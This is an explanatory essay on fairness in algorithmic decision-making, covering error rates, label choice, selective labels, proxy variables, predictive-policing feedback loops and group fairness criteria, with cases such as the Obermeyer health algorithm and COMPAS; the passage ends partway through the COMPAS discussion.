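# Fairness in algorithmic decision-making: making decisions fair and perceived as fair

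## Decisions, predictions and errors: the concepts needed

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer models to make decisions about people, or to advise the employees and officials who make them. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to judge whom to release before trial, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. Nearly all of these systems work by prediction. A model compares a person with many earlier cases and estimates how likely some outcome is, such as repayment or a missed court date. A person or a fixed rule then turns the estimate into a decision. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such decisions are fair to the people they concern.

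Psychometricians, who design and study tests, have examined the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, according to Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021) in *Algorithmic Fairness*. The current literature on algorithms began to grow rapidly in 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, that dispute led many scholars to assume that some mathematical formula must be important to fairness, though others deny this. The debate is hard to follow without knowing what the formulas count.

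### From past cases to a decision

A model for loan decisions learns from past borrowers, using what the lender knew about them at the time and what happened afterwards. The recorded outcome that the model learns to predict is called the label, and it often differs somewhat from the outcome the lender cares about. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a particular loan, but VantageScore 4.0, a common US credit score, predicts more broadly whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on any account within two years. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. They found that serious delinquency among young adults came most often from unpaid phone, television and utility bills, followed by medical bills. Student loans, credit cards, car loans and mortgages accounted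 for a much smaller fraction. A lender who uses the score to decide on a car loan is therefore relying on a prediction of a related but different outcome.

The past cases are also incomplete. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, so the people it turned away have no label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The inputs are the facts about an applicant that the model may use. For US credit scores, these come only from the credit report, which records balances, late payments, bankruptcies and the age of accounts. Credit bureaus may not use race, income, address or age.

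A learning algorithm searches past cases for patterns that connect the inputs to the label and uses them to produce a score. For a loan, the score is an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, compares the ideal score to a lookup table that holds, for every combination of inputs, the share of people with that combination who repaid. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so no lender has enough cases to fill in the table, and the algorithm has to approximate it. A score of 70%, if accurate, means that about 70 of every 100 people who receive it will repay, but nobody can tell from the score which 70 will.

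A score is not yet a decision. The lender still needs a threshold, the lowest score at which it will approve a loan, and the right threshold depends on money as well as on the prediction. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, work it out for a lender that cares only about profit. Let α be the profit on a loan that the borrower repays, β the loss on a default, and γ what the lender would earn by putting the money to another use. Approving an applicant who repays with probability p brings in pα − (1 − p)β on average. That is better than γ when

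p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose a default costs the lender six times what a good loan earns, say $600 against $100, and the lender has no other use for the money. (Barocas and colleagues use this ratio for illustration.) The threshold is then 600/700, or about 86%. If the lender raises its interest rate so that a good loan earns $200, the threshold falls to 600/800, or 75%. An applicant with a score of 80% now gets a loan that the lender would previously have refused, although neither the model nor the score has changed. This ignores the chance that the higher rate itself makes default more likely. If a default cost only as much as a good loan earned, the threshold would be 50%.

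The people who build the score and the people who set the threshold often work in different departments or companies. Scantamburlo and colleagues emphasize this separation because the modeller typically aims at accuracy, while the lender aims at profit and is the one who knows what a refusal will lead to.

Many systems also put a person between the threshold and the outcome. A loan officer may weigh the score against other information and overrule it, and a judge who sees a risk score still decides about release. This human review is not a neutral safeguard. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite research in which people deviated from algorithmic predictions and had trouble judging their quality. Someone also chooses which decisions are available. Researchers usually reduce lending to "grant" or "deny", as Mitchell and colleagues note, though a lender could also offer a different interest rate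 or different terms.

### Two groups and four kinds of result

Fairness research mostly compares groups, usually ones taken from the law. A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Left-handedness is not on the list, and *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives a reason. An employer who rejects left-handed applicants is behaving arbitrarily, but handedness, unlike race and gender, has not shut people out of jobs, schooling, credit and housing all at once.

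Groups often differ, sometimes widely, in their base rate, the share of the group that truly has the predicted outcome. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of white Americans had been at least 90 days late on some account in the previous four years. The median VantageScore was 604 for Black borrowers and 743 for white borrowers. Lenders typically class scores of 600 or below as subprime and scores above 660 as prime. A single threshold between the two medians would exclude most Black borrowers while admitting most white borrowers. We can't infer from base rates alone why groups differ. Observed income and wealth accounted for at most 10–35% of the gaps in delinquency between groups.

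In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In A, 500 applicants would repay a loan, and in B, 300 would. The lender approves 500 people in A, of whom 400 repay and 100 default, and 300 people in B, of whom 240 repay and 60 default.

Every applicant falls into one of the four cells of a grid called a confusion matrix, depending on whether the lender predicted repayment and whether the applicant would repay. "Positive" here means that the lender predicted repayment, and "true" or "false" means that the prediction was right or wrong.

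| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: approved, repays | 400 | 240 |
| False positive: approved, defaults | 100 | 60 |
| False negative: refused, would have repaid | 100 | 60 |
| True negative: refused, would have defaulted | 400 | 640 |

All the usual rates come from dividing one of these numbers by a total. What matters is which total.

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
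| Base rate: would repay, among all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Approval rate: approved, among all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| False negative rate: refused, among those who would repay | 100/500 = 20% | 60/300 = 20% |
| False positive rate: approved, among those who would default | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |
| Positive predictive value: repay, among those approved | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
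| False discovery rate: default, among those approved | 100/500 = 20% | 60/300 = 20% |
| False omission rate: would have repaid, among those refused | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |
| Accuracy: correct predictions, among all applicants | 800/1,000 = 80% | 880/1,000 = 88% |

In symbols, let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and D = 1 if the lender approves. The false positive rate is P(D = 1 | Y = 0), the probability of approval given that the applicant would default. The false discovery rate is P(Y = 0 | D = 1), the probability of default given approval. The two rates are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the approved applicants who would default (100 in A and 60 in B). Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, which is the false discovery rate. Confusing them here would hide a difference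 between the groups, because the false discovery rate is 20% in both while the false positive rate is more than twice as high in A as in B.

The choice of total also reflects who is asking. An applicant who would repay wants to know how often the lender refuses such applicants, which is the false negative rate. The lender doesn't know in advance who will repay, so it wants to know what share of the people it approves will default. Mitchell and colleagues similarly say that rates calculated among people with the same true outcome fit the viewpoint of the people being assessed, while rates calculated among people who received the same decision fit the viewpoint of the decision-maker.

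A real lender could not fill in most of this table, because it sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves (the selective labels problem). It can compute the approval rates and the 80% repayment rate among approved applicants. But it never learns that 160 of the 1,200 people it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the accuracy.

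A "positive" prediction means that the model predicted the outcome in question, and whether that is good for the person depends on what follows. In the loan example, a false positive is a person who gets a loan that a perfect forecaster would have refused them, which perhaps hurts as well as helps them if they default. When a welfare office predicts fraud, a false positive is an honest claimant who comes under investigation. The meaning can vary even within lending. Barocas and colleagues warn that models of loan default commonly treat default as the positive outcome, which often causes confusion. If the loan example is relabelled that way, the lender makes the same decisions, but the false positive rate becomes 20% in both groups, and the false negative rate becomes 20% in A and 8.6% in B. Anyone comparing published error rates therefore has to check which outcome the researchers called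 positive.

### Accurate, fair, and seen as fair

The second table has the direct answer to only one of three separate questions, so it is not enough on its own to judge fairness.

A single figure for the accuracy of predictions can mislead about how well a group is served. The lender is right about 88% of applicants in B and 80% in A, so B appears better served. But a lender that refused every applicant in B would still be right about 70% of them, because 70% would default, and it would deny loans to all 300 who would repay.

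Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to the whole system of prediction and decision, because a prediction affects people only when someone acts on it. They even say that the COMPAS model itself does not discriminate, and that discrimination arises only when judges use its scores. Not everyone accepts such a sharp distinction. Some philosophers hold that merely believing something about a person can wrong them, a debate that Scantamburlo and colleagues acknowledge but set aside. Others see little point in judging a model apart from its likely use. For most purposes, the weaker claim that fairness depends on the whole system is enough. The interest-rate example above supports it, because the same scores can lead to different decisions, and a system that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another.

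People who know all these numbers can still disagree about whether the lender is fair. A defender can point out that the lender refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in each group, and that approved applicants repay equally often in both. A critic can reply that the lender approves half of A but less than a third of B, or that it approves would-be defaulters in A more than twice as often as those in B. Both are reading the table correctly. When base rates differ, an imperfect predictor cannot in general equalise all of these measures at once, so people have to argue about which ones matter.

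Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that a system can satisfy a technical fairness criterion and still seem unjust to the people it affects. They propose a framework and present no data of their own, but their reason is plausible: people judge a system by their own understanding of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. For the same reason, someone could be content with a system that treats them badly. Lindermayr and colleagues also call fairness "fundamentally a human judgment". Actual fairness can still be separate from perceived fairness, as long as a judgement can rest on a factual mistake. For example, if an applicant wrongly believes that the lender used her race, better information could correct her perception of the decision.

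Workplace research on organisational justice has long distinguished several kinds of perceived fairness. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) applies these distinctions to loan recommendations at the non-profit micro-lender Kiva. Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome. Procedural justice is the fairness of the process that led to it, which for Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) includes whether the process is consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to the views of those affected. Interactional justice is the fairness of the explanation and treatment a person receives. Some researchers, including Starke, Baleis and colleagues in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), split it into informational fairness, which concerns explanations, and interpersonal fairness, which concerns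 treatment.

One of the 60 people in group B who would have repaid but did not get a loan may object that she deserved the money, that the lender ignored years of rent paid on time, or that the only reply she got was a two-line email. The false negative rate is relevant to the first complaint. None of the rates in the table reflects the third, because a better letter from the lender would not change them.

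## How training on past decisions reproduces their unfairness

A learning algorithm works from a column of recorded labels, and it adjusts its predictions until they come as close to that column as the inputs allow. The usual measure of closeness is mean squared error, the average of (label − prediction)². Among people who share the same inputs x, the prediction that makes this error smallest is their average label. Suppose the recorded label L differs from the outcome Y that the decision-maker cares about by some distortion e, so that L = Y + e. The prediction with the smallest error is then

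E[L | x] = E[Y | x] + E[e | x],

where E[… | x] means the average among people with inputs x. If clerks mistype records at random, as often too high as too low, the last term is zero and the mistakes cancel out over many cases. If the distortion runs against some kinds of people more than others, and the inputs reveal who those people are, the last term stays. More data will not shrink it, and a better algorithm only estimates the sum more precisely. Testing may not expose it either, because developers usually test a model on records held back from the same source, which contain the same distortion.

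### A label that measures the wrong thing

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software picks out the patients who seem to need them most. By industry estimates, software of this type scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product in live use. The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get, to the product's inputs, label and scores and to the patients' later medical records.

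The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

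The product predicted that label well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. But the score was a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

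The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will underestimate the needs of people on whom the system spends too little.

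The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They also tried something closer to what a developer could do, training three new models on the hospital's data with different labels, again leaving race out.

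| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model also became better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding expensive ones. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

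These results describe one product as it was a decade ago. The health label is also imperfect, because a chronic condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often will tend to look healthier than they are. Counting conditions probably reduces the problem with using cost as the label, but doesn't eliminate it. The choice of label is unsettled in other fields too. For example, the VantageScore label described earlier still treated a long-unpaid phone bill as a delinquency in 2026, and a lender may or may not want that stand-in.

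### Past judgements as labels

Many labels record somebody's opinion, unlike cost, which accurately recorded what insurers and patients paid. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring algorithms often predict past employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, and racial and gender bias can affect both.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied for a job, and 300 in each group would have done it well. The recruiters hired 240 of the suitable men, 150 of the suitable women and nobody else. A model that predicts hiring from sex alone makes the smallest error by scoring men at 24% and women at 15%, although 30% of each group would have done the job well. If the same recruiters choose in the same way the next year, the model will look accurate when the developer checks it against those hires.

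Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example, though outsiders know it only through journalism. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report that drew on five people familiar with the project, Dastin (2018) describes programs that a team began building in 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman explains that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges.

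We don't know exactly what Amazon used as the label. If it was past hiring, the tool copied the recruiters' preferences. If the tool instead looked for resemblance to earlier applicants or staff, it may have copied the make-up of a male-dominated profession even if every recruiter had been fair. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) also reports that the ratings were close to random by the time Amazon shut the project down, so the tool would have been bad at choosing among men as well. Language models can pick up similar associations from ordinary text, without any hiring records.

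### The people nobody checked

Labels can also be missing. Suppose a welfare office divides its claimants into two groups, north and south, with the same amount of fraud in each. Inspectors check people at random, but check twice as many in the north.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True fraud cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claimants checked | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraud cases found | 200 | 100 |
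| Found, as a share of all claimants | 2% | 1% |
| Found, as a share of those checked | 10% | 10% |

If the office's database marks everyone without a proven fraud as honest, a model trained on it will rate northern claimants as twice as risky, even though the true fraud rate is 10% in both groups. The whole error comes from treating unchecked claimants as honest. No inspector made a wrong finding or treated anyone differently during a check.

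Here the office can repair the error by training only on people whom inspectors checked, because the checks were random. If southern inspectors had instead followed up tip-offs and found 300 frauds in their 1,000 checks, a model trained only on checked cases would put fraud at 30% in the south and 10% in the north. Amsterdam also faced this problem because it trained its welfare-screening model on past investigations.

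Past discrimination can leave a model biased in favour of the group that suffered it. A loan officer who holds women to a stricter standard, perhaps after an unrecorded interview, approves only the safest women. Approved women then repay more often than approved men with the same paperwork, so a model trained on approved borrowers would rate female applicants too highly. Even if we know that past decisions were discriminatory, we can't tell which way the model will err unless we know why some outcomes are missing from the data.

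Bail has the same gap in its records, because a defendant whom the judge detains has no chance to miss a court date. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) partly solved this problem for New York City, where courts assign judges to cases nearly at random. If one judge released nearly everyone, her defendants would resemble all defendants, and the share who missed court or were rearrested would show the true risk. No judge is that lenient, but release rates vary and some reach 85% or more, so the economists plotted outcomes against release rates across 268 judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. Among the defendants whom judges did release, the figures were only 27% and 34%.

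The method relies on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges, which nobody can check directly. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a later paper on the same court data, found that selective labels affected accuracy much more than racial disparity. Correcting for the missing outcomes cut a risk model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but left the gap between Black and white defendants almost unchanged. However, New York's judges released 72% of defendants, so outcomes were missing for only 28%. A welfare office that checks a tenth of its claimants would have to estimate outcomes for the other 90%.

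### Too little data on a group

A model can perform poorly for a small group even when every label is correct. Training minimises total error, so a group that makes up a tenth of the cases has roughly a tenth of the influence on the result.

Suppose 10,000 loan applicants have short credit histories. Of these, 9,000 belong to a majority group and 1,000 are recent immigrants. In the majority, a short history is a sign of risk, and only 50% repay. The immigrants have short histories because they arrived recently, and 80% repay. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups will predict the pooled repayment rate of 53% for everyone, which is 3 points too high for the majority and 27 points too low for the immigrants.

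Letting the model distinguish the groups removes this error but can introduce sampling error. The standard error of an estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 immigrants and a true rate of 80%, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.3 points. If only 25 of them share the applicant's other characteristics, it will typically be off by 8 points. More data on the group would reduce this sampling error, but more data in the same proportions would not correct a model that treats the groups as one.

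Poor information about a group can hurt or help its members, depending on how the average case is decided. When a model has little information about someone, its prediction should stay near the average. Under the 86% threshold in the earlier loan example, the average applicant is refused, so reliable borrowers in a poorly documented group are refused too. In bail decisions, the average defendant is released, so poor information can favor release. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates that New York judges had less precise signals of risk for Black defendants than for white ones, and that this imprecision made the racial disparity smaller than it would otherwise have been.

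### Why deleting race does not remove it

Developers often defend a model by pointing out that it doesn't use race. PredPol, which sold software for predicting where crimes would occur, said that leaving race out "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in rival products (The Markup, 2021). The health algorithm also didn't use race.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, separate the direct effect of race, which arises when race is an input, from proxy effects, which arise when other inputs, such as criminal history, are correlated with race. Deleting race removes only the direct effect. The word "women's" on a CV is an obvious proxy for gender, but most proxies are harder to spot, and many are also useful for prediction. A prior conviction, for example, helps predict rearrest but also partly reflects where the police have looked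 for crime.

For linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, the 2024 paper by Arnold and colleagues gives an exact formula. Let Γₖ be the difference in input k between Black and white defendants *who have the same true misconduct potential*, and let βₖ be the weight that the model gives this input. The difference in average risk scores between equally risky Black and white defendants is then

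Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ.

Suppose that, perhaps because of biased policing, 40% of Black defendants but only 30% of equally risky white defendants have a prior felony conviction, and that the model adds 20 points to a defendant's risk score for such a conviction. This input alone then raises the Black defendants' average score by 0.10 × 20 = 2 points relative to the white defendants', even though the model does not use race to calculate anyone's score.

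In the New York data, all twelve of the economists' inputs differed between equally risky Black and white defendants, and nearly all of them raised Black defendants' scores. The total difference was 2.5 percentage points, or 8%. Because so many inputs contributed to it, deleting the worst one or two would have done little to reduce it. The economists instead subtracted the racial difference Γₖ from each input, which brought the gap to zero. Their corrected model also had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. All of that improvement came from fixing the selective labels, and the fairness correction slightly reduced it. The fairness correction requires knowing each defendant's race, so an agency that deletes race from its records could not make it.

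### After deployment

The welfare office in the earlier example has trained a model that wrongly rates northern claimants as twice as risky as southern ones. Suppose the office now allocates next year's 3,000 inspections in proportion to predicted risk. Then 2,000 go north and 1,000 go south, and the inspectors again find about 200 frauds in the north and 100 in the south. The new records match the old ones, and the north will look twice as risky for as long as the office allocates inspections this way. If the office instead sends every inspector north, they find about 300 frauds there and none in the south.

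In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved how such loops behave in a simple model of a city with two areas and one police officer. The model represents crime records as an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls represents the department's estimate of area A's share of crime, and it also determines how likely she is to patrol there next.

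Even when crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls does not reliably settle at one half. Its long-run value is a random draw from a Beta distribution, one of a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1, whose shape here depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely. If it starts with 200 red and 100 black, as in the welfare office example, the split will settle close to two to one.

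Small real differences have a larger effect. Let an officer discover a crime on 10% of her visits to A and 11% of her visits to B. If x is the current share of black balls, the next ball added is black with probability

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)),

which is greater than x whenever both colours are present. At x = 50% it is 52.4%, and at x = 90% it is 90.8%. Each step tends to raise the share of black balls a little further, and in the long run all patrols go to B. An allocation in proportion to crime would have sent 52.4% of them there.

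Crimes that residents report reduce the effect, because reports come in from both areas wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and reports mirror true crime, 53.6% of patrols go to B under the formula of Ensign and colleagues, close to the correct 52.4%. The assumption that reports mirror true crime is optimistic. If residents of one area call the police less readily, reports understate that area's share of crime.

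In a more realistic test, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to 2010 records of drug crime in Oakland, California. In this algorithm, each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby. Lum and Isaac compared its output with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. Estimated drug use was spread widely across the city, but recorded drug crimes were much more concentrated. In the version of the data that Ensign and colleagues used, the area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen comparison area had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area. The algorithm would have disproportionately sent police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes that extra patrols would discover, the algorithm concentrated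 on the same places even more.

The estimates of drug use are open to doubt, since people do not always use or buy drugs near their homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where both researchers worked, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the feedback result does not depend on those estimates. Even initially representative records would become unrepresentative once police patrolled where the algorithm directed them.

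Ensign and colleagues describe two ways to break the loop. The department can patrol at random, so that discoveries reflect the crime rate of each area. Or it can keep the targeted patrols and discard some of the incidents they find. If 90% of patrols go to A, it discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those from B. Survey statisticians similarly weight each response by the inverse of the chance of being sampled. The welfare office would divide 200 frauds by a 20% chance of inspection and 100 by a 10% chance, which gives the correct 1,000 in each group. In simulations with the Oakland data, PredPol's predictions were still noisy after such a correction, but they fluctuated around the correct ratio. The correction works only if every group gets some inspections, because weighting can't recover information about a group that nobody checks, and if officers discover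 crime equally well in both areas.

Simulations cannot show how large these loops are in practice. Police in Oakland did not use the tool, and The Markup noted in 2021 that independent studies were scarce because the companies had not released their raw data. However, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, used randomised trials in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between predictive patrols and ordinary ones. This is evidence that the software did not add a large bias during the trials. But the ordinary patrols may already have been biased, and a slow loop might take longer to appear. Stronger evidence would require following a deployed system through several rounds of retraining, which the best-known studies of predictive policing do not do.

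Lending decisions change the borrowers as well as the records, because repaying raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100, an applicant who repays with probability p can expect a change of 50p − 100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above two-thirds, or about 67%. The lender in the earlier example needed p to be above 86% to make a profit. Lending to applicants with p between 67% and 86% would therefore raise their scores on average but lose the lender money, and lending to those with p below 67% would on average harm both sides.

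*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) analysed how lending rules change a disadvantaged group's average credit score. The average improves most when a bank gives the group more loans than would maximise its profit, but not to people who are unlikely to benefit. A bank that equalises approval rates without considering later effects could lend more than this and leave the group worse off. The model assumes that a refusal does not change an applicant's score, and it requires knowing how loans affect scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead learns these effects from records of what happened after earlier decisions, although such records may cover only some of the people affected.

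### Many firms, one model

A wrongful refusal matters less if the applicant can go elsewhere. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of 1,000 people who would repay a loan. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so on average fewer than one of the 1,000 is refused by all five. If the lenders use the same model, inputs and threshold, they all refuse the same 200 people.

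Each lender's false negative rate is 20% in both cases, so an audit of any one lender would miss the difference. The shared model also keeps lenders from getting evidence of their mistakes. If one of the five lends to an applicant, her repayments enter the data and can correct the others' mistake, but if all five refuse her, nobody learns that she would have repaid.

Real markets fall between these extremes, and firms can make the same mistakes without buying the same product. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, an actuarial society's evaluation of the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that switched from one of these products to another might well have ended up with one that also predicted cost and underestimated Black patients' needs in the same way.

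### Compared with human judges

Flawed records don't prove that an institution should go back to human judgement, because people made most of the decisions in them. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes American criminal justice as inconsistent, often mistaken and unequal in its effects. Different judges treat similar defendants differently, and before trial they release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

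A fair comparison of algorithms and judges on bail has to account for selective labels, meaning that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used the near-random assignment of judges and, according to Arnold and colleagues, showed that algorithms can reduce racial disparities while predicting better than judges. But an ordinary algorithm need not achieve this. In New York, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and Arnold and colleagues (2022) conservatively estimated that 4.2 of those points separated defendants with the same misconduct potential. In a 2021 paper, they had tested a machine-learning model that did not use race as an input and recommended releasing as many people as the judges did. It produced a gap of 7.9 points between equally risky white and Black defendants, and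 a simpler regression model produced a gap of 6.7.

So by this measure, a fairly standard algorithm would have been less even-handed than the judges, at least on data from 2008 to 2013. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two estimates come from separate analyses. The corrected model from the 2024 paper better supports the view that algorithms are less biased than people, since it removed the gap in risk scores and was more accurate than the conventional model. It seems that careful design can make this view true, but that it shouldn't be presumed of algorithms in general.

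The hospital data similarly suggest that a better label would have raised the share of Black patients in that hospital's care programme far more than doctors' discretion did. Doctors had the final say on many admissions, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing the patients with the worst predicted health instead would have given 29.2%.

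Misconduct in the bail studies includes rearrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. This is a problem for judges and algorithms alike. If two defendants behave identically after release but only one lives on a heavily policed street, the data may record misconduct only for that one. Arnold and colleagues take such differences as given to isolate the effect of the release decision. Their method fills in the labels missing for detained defendants but cannot correct labels distorted by policing.

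## Group measures of fairness and why they conflict

In the loan example, the lender's defender and critic pointed to different rows of the same table. Most measures of group fairness require one or two of those rows to be equal across groups. G is the applicant's group. As before, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and D = 1 if the lender approves.

Demographic parity means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

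P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

It takes no account of who would repay. The lender in the example violates it, with approval rates of 50% and 30%.

Equalized odds means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in both groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B), and
P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B).

The lender meets half of this requirement. It refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in each group, but approves 20% of group A's applicants who would default and 8.6% of group B's.

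Predictive parity means that approved applicants repay equally often:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

The lender satisfies it, at 80% in both groups.

Calibration within groups concerns the score S, before anyone applies a threshold. For every score s and every group g,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

For instance, 70% of the people in group B with a score of 70% should repay. Some tools give scores from 1 to 10, which are not probabilities. For these tools, researchers check only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group.

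Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse, but a score can satisfy one without the other. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. If every approved applicant has an estimate of 60% in one group and 90% in the other, the estimates can be perfectly calibrated even though approved applicants in the two groups repay at very different rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) treated equal predictive values as a consequence of calibration, a mistake corrected in the 2017 revision.

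### The COMPAS dispute

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail. The COMPAS software, made by Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10 without using race as an input. One score was meant to predict whether the defendant would commit a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Judges could see it when deciding whom to release before trial.

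For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. It counted a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The outcome in the counts below is a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
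|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51.4% | 966/2,454 = 39.4% |

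ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had labelled white defendants as lower risk far more often than Black defendants.

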